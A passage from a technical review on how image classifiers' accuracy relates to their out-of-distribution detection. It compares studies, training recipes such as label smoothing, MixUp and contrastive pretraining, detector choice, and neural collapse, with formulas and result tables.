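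The 525 classifiers also differ in architecture, size and pretraining, any of which could affect both accuracy and detection. Parameter count alone had a correlation of 0.45 with AUROC. ImageNet-21k includes the classes that the test treats as unknown, so networks pretrained on it have already been trained on examples of them. Vaze and colleagues had noticed this problem with a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The ViT departed from the general trend, but its pretraining had included categories from both the easy and the hard set.

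Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 54 classifiers with nine types of architecture and six of pretraining. Among weak and middling classifiers, the AUROC of MSP rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the AUROC on images of other ImageNet categories became more scattered. The best networks had a much higher AUROC than others with almost the same accuracy, and they had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of the OOD images. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) also found that the type of pretraining strongly affects how well ViTs detect OOD inputs and which detector works best for them.

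The relation between accuracy and AUROC can also change with the OOD score, so a correlation measured with MSP may not hold for other scores. When Galil and colleagues replaced MSP with the maximum logit, detection became worse for most of the classifiers but improved by 10.6% for the ViT that had the best detection of all.

### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

Training a classifier on wrong labels is a direct way to make it less accurate. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers using three small architectures and 22 sets of labels. Some of the wrong labels came from crowd workers or shopping websites, and others were synthetic errors at the same rates, between 9% and 40%. The test labels were always clean. They ran 20 post-hoc detectors on each classifier and took the median AUROC over seven OOD test sets.

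Even at the lowest rate of wrong labels, 9% of CIFAR-10 labels, the median detection AUROC over all classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5%. Accuracy fell too, so accuracy and AUROC were correlated, but the strength of the correlation varied widely between detectors. It was strongest for MSP and generally weaker for detectors that use earlier layers of the network.

Accuracy did not fully determine how much label errors harmed detection. At the same error rate, label errors spread randomly over the images and errors made by people left classifiers about equally accurate, but the random errors harmed detection more. In one case, detection was better with noisy labels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of clothing and recorded the best result for each detector. With 38% of the labels randomly wrong, the best AUROC of MSP fell from 77.57% to 73.89%, but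 the best AUROC of GRAM, which compares the correlations between features in several layers with those in the training data, rose from 91.04% to 95.37%.

To find out why MSP's OOD detection performance follows classifier accuracy so closely, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues computed AUROC separately for the ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly and those it mislabels. MSP's median AUROC on mislabelled inputs was about 50%, which means it could not distinguish the classifier's mistakes from OOD inputs. This did not improve as the classifier became more accurate.

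### A mechanical link between accuracy and AUROC

AUROC compares a random ID input with a random OOD input. The classifier labels that ID input correctly with probability $a$, its accuracy, and mislabels it with probability $1-a$. By the law of total probability,

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

In the earlier example of four ID and four OOD inputs, the three correctly labelled ID inputs win 10 of their 12 comparisons (83.3%), and the mislabelled one wins 2 of 4 (50%). Accuracy is 75%, so the formula gives $0.75 \times 83.3\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 75\%$, as before.

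Now suppose that accuracy rises by $\Delta a$ while the two conditional AUROCs stay the same. The overall AUROC then changes by

$$\Delta\text{AUROC} = \Delta a\,\big(\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}\big)$$

A detector benefits in this way only if it scores mislabelled inputs lower than correctly labelled ones. Krumpl and colleagues measured both conditional AUROCs for their 56 networks. Their averages for three detectors give the following gains from four additional points of accuracy:

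| OOD score | AUROC, correctly labelled | AUROC, mislabelled | Mechanical gain from 4 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 0.92 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.13% | 83.96% | 0.21 points |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 0.00 points |

With MSP, AUROC rises by 0.9 points even if the network's outputs on OOD inputs don't change, because fewer ID inputs have low confidence. With GRAM, AUROC doesn't rise, because the score is unrelated to whether the prediction is right. When Krumpl and colleagues used GRAM to separate correct predictions from mistakes, the AUROC was 50.03%, compared with 84.75% for MSP.

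Modern classifiers differ too little in accuracy for the mechanical gain to be large. If a new training recipe changes AUROC by several points, it must have changed the conditional AUROCs, which measure how the scores of OOD inputs compare with those of ID inputs of the same kind.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use their result to criticise the advice that improving the classifier is enough to improve detection, since MSP still has trouble separating a better classifier's remaining mistakes from OOD inputs. MSP separates the two better in networks trained on clean labels. It averages 67.70% on misclassified inputs in the table, and on an ordinary ResNet-50 all 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested did better than chance on them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also question whether a detector should accept misclassified inputs at all, because rejecting them keeps the system from acting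 on a wrong label.

### One architecture, 56 networks

Krumpl and colleagues designed their study to avoid the differences in architecture, size and training data that complicate earlier studies. All 56 of their networks are ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, so none had seen the OOD categories in pretraining, and none was trained specifically for OOD detection. Of the eight OOD test sets, two are near-OOD, three far-OOD, two extreme and one synthetic. All 21 detectors are post-hoc. Where a detector had adjustable settings, they tuned them instead of using the defaults, which the detectors' inventors had usually chosen for ordinary networks.

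The table groups the networks by training method and shows the average result for each group. The results for individual networks come from Krumpl and colleagues and are themselves averages over all detectors and OOD sets.

| Training | Networks | Average accuracy | Average AUROC | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 1 | 76.2% | 89.1% | – |
| Adversarial training | 15 | 69.9% | 84.4% | 70.6–88.9% |
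| Data augmentation | 22 | 75.6% | 87.4% | 79.7–89.7% |
| Contrastive or self-supervised pretraining | 7 | 74.2% | 84.8% | 79.0–88.0% |
| Improved training recipes | 10 | 79.7% | 81.7% | 74.3–86.7% |
| Fixed random filters | 1 | 74.9% | 79.8% | – |

AUROC first rises with accuracy and then falls. The Spearman correlation between the two is 0.38 for networks up to the baseline's accuracy of 76.19%, −0.082 for those above it, and 0.04 across all networks. The pattern appears in all four categories of OOD data, and also when FPR95 replaces AUROC.

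These coefficients treat each combination of a network, a detector and a category of OOD data as a separate point. Most of the variation between these points is unrelated to accuracy. Digits, for example, are easier to detect than near-OOD photographs whichever network is used, and this variation brings the coefficients closer to zero. If each network counts once, with its average AUROC, the correlation is 0.76 up to the baseline, −0.58 from the baseline upwards and 0.01 overall. The published −0.082 is therefore a weak correlation among individual results, and the fall is clearer in the networks' averages.

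The rise comes mostly from 15 networks adversarially trained at different strengths. In adversarial training, a network learns from images with small perturbations chosen to increase its loss, and stronger perturbations further reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. As the perturbations in this collection grow, accuracy falls from 75.90% to 54.55% and average AUROC from 88.90% to 70.62%. The correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is 0.96 among these 15 networks, but only 0.29 among the 14 other networks less accurate than the baseline. The rise is therefore weak evidence about what happens when accuracy is low for other reasons.

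The mechanical link does not explain the rise either. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC is about ten points higher on correctly labelled inputs than on mislabelled ones, so a 21-point difference in accuracy accounts for about two of the 18 points of AUROC. Strong adversarial training must also make it harder to tell OOD inputs from ID inputs that the network labels correctly. Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC follows the same rise and fall on both correctly labelled and mislabelled inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, by contrast, found that AUROC on mislabelled inputs hardly varied with accuracy.

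The fall also depends more on training method than on accuracy itself. It comes mainly from the ten networks trained with improved recipes and a few of those trained with data augmentation. Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and AUROC within either the recipe group or the augmentation group. Eight networks have nearly the same accuracy, between 77.3% and 77.7%, yet their average AUROCs range from 79.0% to 89.7%. Accuracy can also rise above the baseline without making detection worse, since two networks, both trained with data augmentation, beat the baseline on both measures, though by only about half a point of AUROC.

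### How much depends on the detector

An engineer uses one detector and can choose it to suit the network, so an average over 21 detectors may not reflect the results they would get. The curves for individual detectors differ considerably. Up to the baseline, AUROC rises steeply for MSP but only a little for the nearest-neighbour score. Above the baseline, AUROC falls sharply for ReAct and SCALE, which alter the network's features before computing a score. It hardly falls for GRAM and does not fall for KLM, which compares the class probabilities with the average probabilities for each class.

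The detectors whose performance fell most had their best or nearly best results on the baseline network. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the designers of these detectors tuned them, perhaps unintentionally, to the ordinary networks they used for testing. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large feature values, which works only if OOD inputs produce such values. If a new training recipe changes the typical feature values, ReAct can fail even when the features still contain the information needed to detect OOD inputs. A low average AUROC may therefore reflect a poor match between the network and the detectors.

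GRAM is more stable. Its average AUROC over the whole collection is 1.74 points below its result on the baseline, and it has the second-best average rank of the 21 detectors. SCALE has the best average rank, though its results vary widely between networks. Choosing the best detector for each network would raise every average, probably most for the networks with improved recipes, and might make the fall much smaller. However, an engineer needs some suitable OOD data to make that choice.

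Krumpl and colleagues measured the importance of these matches with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among its possible sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Category of OOD data | 34.22% |
| Interaction of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network | 9.69% |
| Interaction of network, detector and OOD category | 8.66% |
| Detector | 7.08% |
| Interaction of detector and OOD category | 5.30% |
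| Interaction of network and OOD category | 3.39% |
| Remainder | 10.62% |

The share for "network" measures how much networks differ in their average results across all detectors and OOD categories. The share for the interaction of network and detector measures how far a network's results with a particular detector depart from what the network's average and the detector's average would predict. The interaction's share is more than twice the network share and three times the detector share. Without the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors do poorly, it grows to about a third of the variation. Whether a detector suits the network therefore matters more than which network or detector is better on average.

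Each network has a single accuracy, so accuracy can explain at most the 9.69% of the variation in AUROC that comes from differences between networks. Even if a network's average AUROC were an exact linear function of its accuracy, the Pearson correlation across all the individual results would be only $\sqrt{0.0969}$, or about 0.31.

To see whether the findings hold beyond ResNet-50, Krumpl and colleagues tested four ViTs also trained only on ImageNet. The ViTs were more accurate, but their average AUROC was no higher. Distance-based detectors and GRAM again stayed fairly stable, while detectors that alter the features did much worse. Four networks are too few for a correlation, but the result contrasts with that of Galil and colleagues, who found the best detection in a subset of ViTs. Pretraining is a likely reason for the difference, since networks in the earlier study could have learned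 from ImageNet-21k before being tested on its classes.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies made different comparisons, and most of their results are compatible.

| Study | What varies between classifiers | OOD score | Relation between accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues, small benchmarks | Training method and dataset | MSP and two trained scores | 0.95 (Pearson) |
| Vaze and colleagues, ImageNet | Mainly architecture | Confidence-type score | 0.88 hard, 0.63 easy (Pearson) |
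| Galil and colleagues | Architecture, size, recipe, pretraining | MSP | 0.65; 0.34 to 0.43 in the top fifth (Spearman) |
| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | Label noise, architecture, dataset | 20 detectors | Positive, strongest for MSP |
| Li and colleagues | Architecture and pretraining | MSP | Nearly linear, then scattered from about 75% accuracy |
| Krumpl and colleagues | Training recipe only | 21 detectors | 0.38, then −0.082; 0.04 overall (Spearman) |

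A collection that includes weak classifiers usually shows a positive relation between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection. A classifier that learned from wrong labels, or that is too small for its task, has features that are poor both for telling known classes apart and for recognising unknown ones. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s have the same effect on the lower part of the curve. A collection of strong classifiers mostly lacks this source of correlation, and the results depend on how each classifier reached its high accuracy.

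Larger networks and broader pretraining tend to improve both accuracy and detection. Galil and colleagues included models with these advantages, which may be why the correlation stayed positive even among their most accurate classifiers. Krumpl and colleagues excluded such models, so any gain in accuracy over the baseline had to come from the training recipe, and many of the recipes that raised accuracy also made the features less suitable for the detectors. The negative correlation that Wang, Vaze and Han reported on large benchmarks in 2024 comes from a narrower set of models, in a study of training on outliers.

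Much of the earlier evidence relies on MSP, which benefits from higher accuracy through the mechanical link. Among the detectors that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested, MSP's performance correlated most strongly with accuracy. An engineer who uses GRAM or a nearest-neighbour score therefore has less reason to expect a more accurate classifier to detect out-of-distribution inputs better.

When a plot combines several training datasets, part of the correlation between accuracy and detection comes from differences in the datasets' difficulty, as in the small benchmarks of Vaze and colleagues and the label-noise study. Taking the unknown classes from ImageNet-21k favours networks pretrained on those classes. That advantage is real in applications where the unknown inputs resemble the pretraining data, but it will not carry over to inputs that the pretraining data did not contain, such as medical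 scans or faulty sensor readings.

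## Which training recipes raise accuracy but weaken detection?

Some of the ResNet-50s that Krumpl and colleagues studied are more accurate than the one trained the ordinary way. Their average AUROC ranges from less than one point above that baseline to almost fifteen points below it, so how much detection changes depends on the recipe used to raise accuracy. The table lists seven recipes, with AUROC and FPR95 averaged over all detectors and OOD test sets.

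| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.19% | 89.07% | 42.05% |
| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 89.54% | 40.22% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% | 40.78% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% | 52.89% |
| Supervised contrastive pretraining | 77.37% | 79.02% | 63.43% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% | 58.89% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% | 57.85% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% | 62.90% |

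TorchVision 2, the second training recipe of a widely used software library, cuts the ordinary network's test errors by a fifth but lowers AUROC by 14.7 points. A1, a recipe from the timm library of image models, scores ten points higher than TorchVision 2 on AUROC while losing less than a point of accuracy. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger data augmentation and a running average of the network's weights, so its result alone cannot show which of these lowers AUROC.

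### Label smoothing and the largest logit

Ordinary training gives the correct class a target probability of one and every other class zero. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. If $p(k\mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ for input $x$, the average target becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,p(k\mid x)+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target for an unambiguous image is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for every other class.

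Label smoothing limits how far apart the logits should be. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit rises above the others. With smoothing of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\log(0.9001/0.0001)$, or about 9.1, and larger gaps increase it. But the loss penalizes larger gaps only on training inputs. An OOD input whose top logit exceeds every other logit by 10 would have a confidence of 95.7%, higher than the 90.01% of an ID input that matches its target.

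A network that matched the smoothed targets exactly would still rank ID inputs correctly by confidence, because the target rises with the true probability, but real networks rank them less well. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that avoid errors by declining to answer when their confidence is low. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, changing only $\alpha$ between runs. Smoothing slightly reduced the error over all inputs. But when the networks could decline their lowest-confidence inputs, the smoothed ones made more errors on the rest, and a larger $\alpha$ made this worse. With an error limit of 1%, the smoothed networks had to decline almost every input.

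The explanation lies in the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. Let $q_k$ be the network's softmax probability for class $k$. The gradients for ordinary and smoothed labels are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ord}}}{\partial z_k}=q_k-p(k\mid x),\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{LS}}}{\partial z_k}=q_k-(1-\alpha)\,p(k\mid x)-\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the effect of smoothing, $\alpha\,\big(p(k\mid x)-1/K\big)$. For the predicted class, $p(k\mid x)$ is the chance that the prediction is right, or $1-P_{\text{err}}$. Smoothing therefore adds

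$$\alpha\Big(1-P_{\text{err}}-\frac1K\Big)$$

to the gradient of the largest logit. Training moves logits against their gradient, so this term pushes the largest logit down, and it pushes hardest when the prediction is likely to be right.

Label smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes can treat two images differently even when the network is equally confident on both. If the first prediction has a 95% chance of being right and the second 30%, the downward pushes on the predicted class's logit are 0.0949 and 0.0299, so the push is about three times as strong on the image where high confidence is justified. The ranking gets worse because networks fit some parts of the data better than others, so predictions with the same confidence have different chances of being right.

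On test images, as expected, the smoothed ResNet-50 had larger maximum logits on its mistakes than on its correct answers when confidence was equal, while the ordinary network had similar logits on both. The smoothed network's logits can therefore still help identify its mistakes. Dividing them by their overall size and using the largest result as the score recovered most of the lost performance, but did little for ordinary networks. *MaxSup* (2025) instead changes the training, penalising the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the correct class.

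### From mistakes to OOD inputs

OOD inputs don't contribute to the training gradient, so this argument applies to them only indirectly. If an OOD input gets its large logit from features it shares with ID inputs that the network often mislabels, smoothing would suppress that logit less than the logits of well-classified ID inputs. The OOD input would then rise in the ranking. Nothing in the loss guarantees this, and Xia and colleagues leave the effect on OOD detection an open question.

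One label-smoothing experiment mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. Each ResNet-50 accepted the 10% of images on which it was most confident. Sketches made up 12.6% of the accepted images with ordinary training, 18.3% with smoothing at $\alpha=0.1$ and 26.0% at $\alpha=0.3$. The network mislabelled 6.4% of the accepted sketches with ordinary training, and 17.8% and 27.4% respectively with smoothing. Smoothing thus raised the confidence ranking of sketches relative to photographs. Because the sketches belong to the training classes, the experiment measures performance under covariate shift, not the detection of unknown classes.

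A direct test came earlier. Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different amounts of smoothing. A suitable amount improved test accuracy on all three, but every amount lowered OOD AUROC, and larger amounts lowered it more. They point out that the smoothed loss has two parts:

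$$(1-\alpha)\,H(y,q)+\alpha\,H(u,q)$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the ordinary label and $u$ is the uniform distribution. Label smoothing applies the term $H(u,q)$ to ID images, whereas outlier exposure applies it to outliers, so label smoothing partly trains the network to treat ID images as outliers.

Soft labels do not always weaken detection. Lee and Cheon also trained student networks to reproduce a teacher's class probabilities. Training the teacher with outliers had reduced its CIFAR-100 accuracy from 76.63% to 75.58%. A student trained only on ID images and the teacher's probabilities reached 76.80%, and across their tests the students detected OOD inputs about as well as their teachers. Unlike label smoothing, which adds the same uniform component to every image's label, a teacher's probabilities vary from image to image and show which classes resemble each other.

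The harm from label smoothing also depends on the detection score. In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that smoothing usually helps a nearest-neighbour score that combines several layers. For a small network trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised AUROC from 72.2% to 85.5%. For a network trained on handwritten digits, AUROC rose on three test sets and fell slightly on two.

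Bahri and colleagues explain the benefit of label smoothing for distance scores by arguing that it pulls the features of each class together, and pulls ID inputs in faster than OOD ones. Suppose an unusual ID input is at distance 3 from its nearest training example and an OOD input is at distance 2.5, so a distance score ranks them wrongly. If smoothing halves the first distance and reduces the second by a fifth, they become 1.5 and 2.0, and the ranking is correct. Bahri and colleagues prove that this increases the ratio of OOD to ID distances, but the proof assumes that ID inputs are pulled in faster, which they observed in small networks. That assumption may not hold for every OOD input, especially one whose features lie inside a training class.

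### MixUp and CutMix

MixUp trains on weighted averages of two images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. Both mix the labels in the same proportion. For MixUp, with images $x_a$ and $x_b$ and labels $y_a$ and $y_b$,

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_a+(1-\lambda)x_b,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_a+(1-\lambda)y_b$$

The loss on a mixed image is lowest when the network assigns the two classes probabilities $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, which corresponds to a logit gap of $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, or only 0.85 for a 70:30 mixture. In ordinary training, the loss on an unambiguous image keeps falling as the logit gap grows, so training on mixtures encourages large logits much less.

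Krumpl and colleagues measured how the features change and how well two detectors then separate ImageNet from iNaturalist. They report the variance and length of the features relative to the ordinary network.

| Training | Feature variance | Mean feature length | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 57% | 76% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
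| CutMix | 32% | 48% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 24% | 34% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

The maximum logits of ID and OOD images overlap more with each recipe down the table. Shrinking ID and OOD features in the same proportion would not cause this, because dividing every logit by a constant leaves their order unchanged. But the lengths of ID features also become less uniform relative to their mean. With TorchVision 2, the mean length falls by about two thirds but the standard deviation by only a quarter. A score that grows with feature length will therefore vary more among ID inputs, relative to its mean, so more of them will score below OOD inputs.

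Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp and CutMix also nearly remove the usual gap in AUROC between correctly classified and misclassified ID inputs, for all 21 detectors. In these networks, lowering test error therefore does almost nothing by itself to raise AUROC.

RegMixup adds a MixUp term to the ordinary loss, so the network still trains on unmixed images, and it weakens detection much less than MixUp does. Its accuracy is 76.69%, and its average AUROC is 88.14%, less than a point below the ordinary network's. But it also gains less accuracy than MixUp, so these results don't show that a network can get MixUp's full accuracy gain without the loss in detection.

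### Why ReAct, ASH and SCALE lose more

ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the features before computing a score. ReAct clips large feature values, ASH sets the smallest features to zero and rescales the others, and SCALE multiplies all features by a factor that depends on how much of their total lies in the largest ones. All three rely on a difference between ID and OOD features that researchers observed in ordinary networks.

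ReAct can stop working when the training recipe changes, as a small example shows. Let the score be the sum of four features. An ID input has features 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.7, which add up to 3.4. An OOD input has 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 4.0, which add up to 4.4, so it scores higher than the ID input. If ReAct clips each feature at 1, the ID score stays at 3.4 and the OOD score falls to 1.4. Now suppose another recipe gives the OOD input four features of 0.9. Its score is 3.6, still higher than the ID score, and clipping changes nothing because no feature exceeds 1.

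In the ordinary network, each feature's average activation is nearly constant over ID images, and lower but more variable over OOD images. This pattern weakens under MixUp and CutMix and further under TorchVision 2, where the share of features close to zero is also more than a hundred times as high, so ASH, which removes the smallest features, removes much less. ReAct is better than the maximum logit on the first three networks in the table and worse on the fourth.

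Nearest-neighbour scores and GRAM also use measurements of the training data, but they rely on fewer assumptions about OOD inputs because they test for many kinds of difference from the training images. A recipe that changes the network's features changes them for the training images too, so the training measurements change along with the test inputs' features. The nearest-neighbour score uses features scaled to length one, so overall shrinkage does not affect it. GRAM also uses earlier layers, which may keep information about simple inputs, such as digits, that the last layer has lost.

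Krumpl and colleagues tuned the percentile at which ReAct clips, so poor tuning does not explain the difference. Another distance-based detector, fDBD, uses the distance from the features to the boundary between classes. It lost only 2.17 points of AUROC on average relative to the ordinary network. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for networks with modern recipes or strong regularisation. A team that upgrades its classifier but keeps ReAct may therefore lose much more detection performance than one that also changes the detector.

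### Contrastive pretraining

Contrastive pretraining learns the features first and fits the classification layer afterwards. The supervised version pulls together images with the same label and pushes the others apart. For image $i$, with features $h_i$ scaled to length one, the loss is

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{h_i\cdot h_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{h_i\cdot h_a/\tau}}$$

where $P_i$ contains the other images with the same label and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, used this loss as the first stage of training and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.89% to 76.11%.

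On ImageNet, the supervised contrastive network is more accurate than the ordinary one, but its AUROC for out-of-distribution detection is ten points lower. The contrastive loss may cause this in two ways. It depends only on the angles between features, so it doesn't train the network to make feature length informative, and many detectors use feature length. It also pulls together the features of all images in a class, which can remove differences that would help a detector recognize an unknown class. Nobody has tested either explanation on this network.

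Pretraining without labels gives more mixed results. Two such methods, DINO and SimCLRv2, reach accuracies of 75.32% and 74.96%, slightly below ordinary training. Their AUROCs, 87.46% and 87.99%, are one to two points lower than the ordinary network's, but their FPR95s, 40.19% and 41.76%, are slightly better. Another method, SwAV, has almost the same accuracy as DINO but an FPR95 of 53.38%. In this collection, only the supervised version raises accuracy at the expense of detection.

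### Detection during training

Detection can also improve and then worsen within one training run. *Unleashing Mask* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tracked a DenseNet-101 network as it learned CIFAR-10. With the energy score, FPR95 was lowest after about 60 of 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Test accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling after that, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the decline in detection. The network became more confident on both ID and OOD images, and their scores overlapped more.

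Some versions saved during training also detected better than the final one with other architectures and learning-rate schedules, and on CIFAR-100. Selection accounts for part of this, because the best of many saved versions will usually beat the last one even if the differences are random. The growing overlap after epoch 60 is stronger evidence of a real decline in detection.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical training images, which networks tend to learn last. Fitting these images may require the network to accept unusual features as signs of a known class. To reverse the process, they switch off a random part of a finished network's weights, which makes it misclassify atypical images, and record the average loss $\ell^*$. They then fine-tune the full network on

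$$|\ell-\ell^*|+\ell^*$$

where $\ell$ is its current training loss. When $\ell$ falls below $\ell^*$, training pushes it back up, so the network forgets some of what it learned late.

| Training data | Network | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Finished | 94.01% | 92.07% | 42.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | After forgetting | 92.80% | 93.73% | 33.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | Finished | 74.86% | 76.29% | 78.46% |
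| CIFAR-100 | After forgetting | 64.55% | 76.22% | 74.05% |

The trade-off is reasonable on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy drops by ten points for a small improvement in FPR95 and none in AUROC. A variant of the method keeps accuracy unchanged by classifying with the original weights and detecting with a separately pruned copy, though this requires two versions of the network. Its FPR95 is 30.71% on CIFAR-10 and 72.21% on CIFAR-100.

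Stopping training when accuracy peaks does not find the stage at which the network best detects OOD inputs. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, networks stopped at that point had an AUROC of 92.75%, compared with 92.72% for fully trained ones. Finding the best stage directly would require OOD data similar to the inputs the system will receive in use.

More recent results for finished networks show that longer training can improve or worsen detection. In the 2026 collection of Krumpl and colleagues, training with PixMix, which blends training images with complex patterns, for 180 epochs instead of 90 raised accuracy from 77.43% to 78.18% but lowered AUROC from 88.07% to 87.29%. For MoCo v3, a method of pretraining without labels, going from 100 to 1,000 epochs raised both accuracy, from 68.99% to 74.62%, and AUROC, from 84.11% to 85.58%. The MoCo v3 network was much weaker after 100 epochs than the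 PixMix network was after 90, so it still had general features to learn.

### Changes that help both

Only AutoAugment and AugMix beat ordinary training on accuracy, AUROC and FPR95. AutoAugment applies automatically chosen changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, while AugMix blends several altered copies of one image. Both make the training images more varied but leave each with a single label, whereas MixUp and CutMix train the network to divide its probability between classes. This suggests that mixing the labels does more harm than altering the images, although the networks also differ in other ways, including the length of training.

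Training on a side task can also improve detection, as predicting rotation did on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5. To predict rotation, a network needs details of an object's shape that it may not need for classification, and these details can help it detect unfamiliar objects.

The same change can help one architecture and harm another. Zhu and colleagues varied two common forms of regularisation on CIFAR-10: weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With ODIN as the detector, the results were:

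| Training | DenseNet accuracy | DenseNet AUROC | Wide ResNet accuracy | Wide ResNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 93.67% | 91.67% | 93.86% | 86.24% |
| Weight decay of 0.001 | 94.26% | 88.93% | 94.91% | 86.34% |
| Dropout of 0.4 | 82.55% | 84.95% | 94.20% | 88.24% |

Weight decay made both the DenseNet and the Wide ResNet more accurate but weakened detection only in the DenseNet. Dropout improved accuracy and detection in the Wide ResNet but greatly reduced both in the DenseNet. The smallest of these differences may be due to chance, since the comparison does not include the variation between runs, but the larger ones show that a recipe's effect on one network does not reliably predict its effect on another.

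LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the loss specifically to improve OOD detection. It divides the logits by their overall length during training:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $\tau$ a constant. On a correctly classified image, an ordinary network can always reduce its loss by multiplying all its logits by the same number, which raises its confidence without improving its ability to tell classes apart. With LogitNorm, this multiplication has no effect on the loss. The network can improve only by changing the relative sizes of its logits.

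LogitNorm can lower accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 tests of Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, a ResNet-50 reached 69.89% with LogitNorm, against 73.89% with ordinary training, 74.66% with label smoothing and 78.30% with MixUp. The LogitNorm network's confidence was also far below its accuracy, with a calibration error of 67.80%, because the loss does not determine the size of the raw logits. Low confidence does not itself prevent detection. Feature collapse may be a greater problem for detectors that use the network's features. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two kinds of collapse under LogitNorm and extends the method to prevent them.

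## How do architecture and feature geometry shift the balance?

Training recipes affect detection largely by changing where a network's features lie, and architecture also affects this. Late in training, the features of ordinary classifiers approach a pattern called neural collapse, in which each class's features shrink towards one point and these points spread out evenly.

### Neural collapse with three classes

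*Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) describes four parts of neural collapse. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ the mean feature vector of all training images.

- The features of each training image approach the mean of their class.
- The centred class means $\mu_c-\mu_G$ approach equal lengths, with equal angles between them.
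- The final-layer weights $w_c$ come to point in the same directions as the centred class means.
- The classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

The number of classes fixes the angle. Scale the centred means to length one and call them $u_1,\dots,u_K$. They add up to zero, and each pair has the same cosine $a$, so

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_c u_c\Big\rVert^2=K+K(K-1)\,a,\qquad a=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

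With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is $-1/2$ and the angle is 120°, so the means form an equilateral triangle around the origin. With ten classes the angle is 96.4°, and with 1,000 it is barely more than 90°. The general shape is called a simplex, and no other arrangement with equal angles puts the classes further apart.

Cross-entropy favors this arrangement because the loss keeps falling as a feature vector aligns with the weights of its own class and points away from those of the others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a proof that this arrangement is the only global minimum in a simplified model, where the features can take any values and the loss penalizes large weights and features. They also note that collapse often appears on the training images but not the test images, so it does not by itself explain low test error.

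Researchers measure the first part of the pattern by comparing the spread within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the spread between class means, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\text{NC1}=\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{+}\big)$$

The plus sign denotes a pseudo-inverse, and a lower NC1 means stronger collapse. If the three corners of the triangle lie at distance 1 from the origin and the features of each class have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, NC1 is 0.33. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 lowers NC1 to 0.013.

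### When tight clusters help detection

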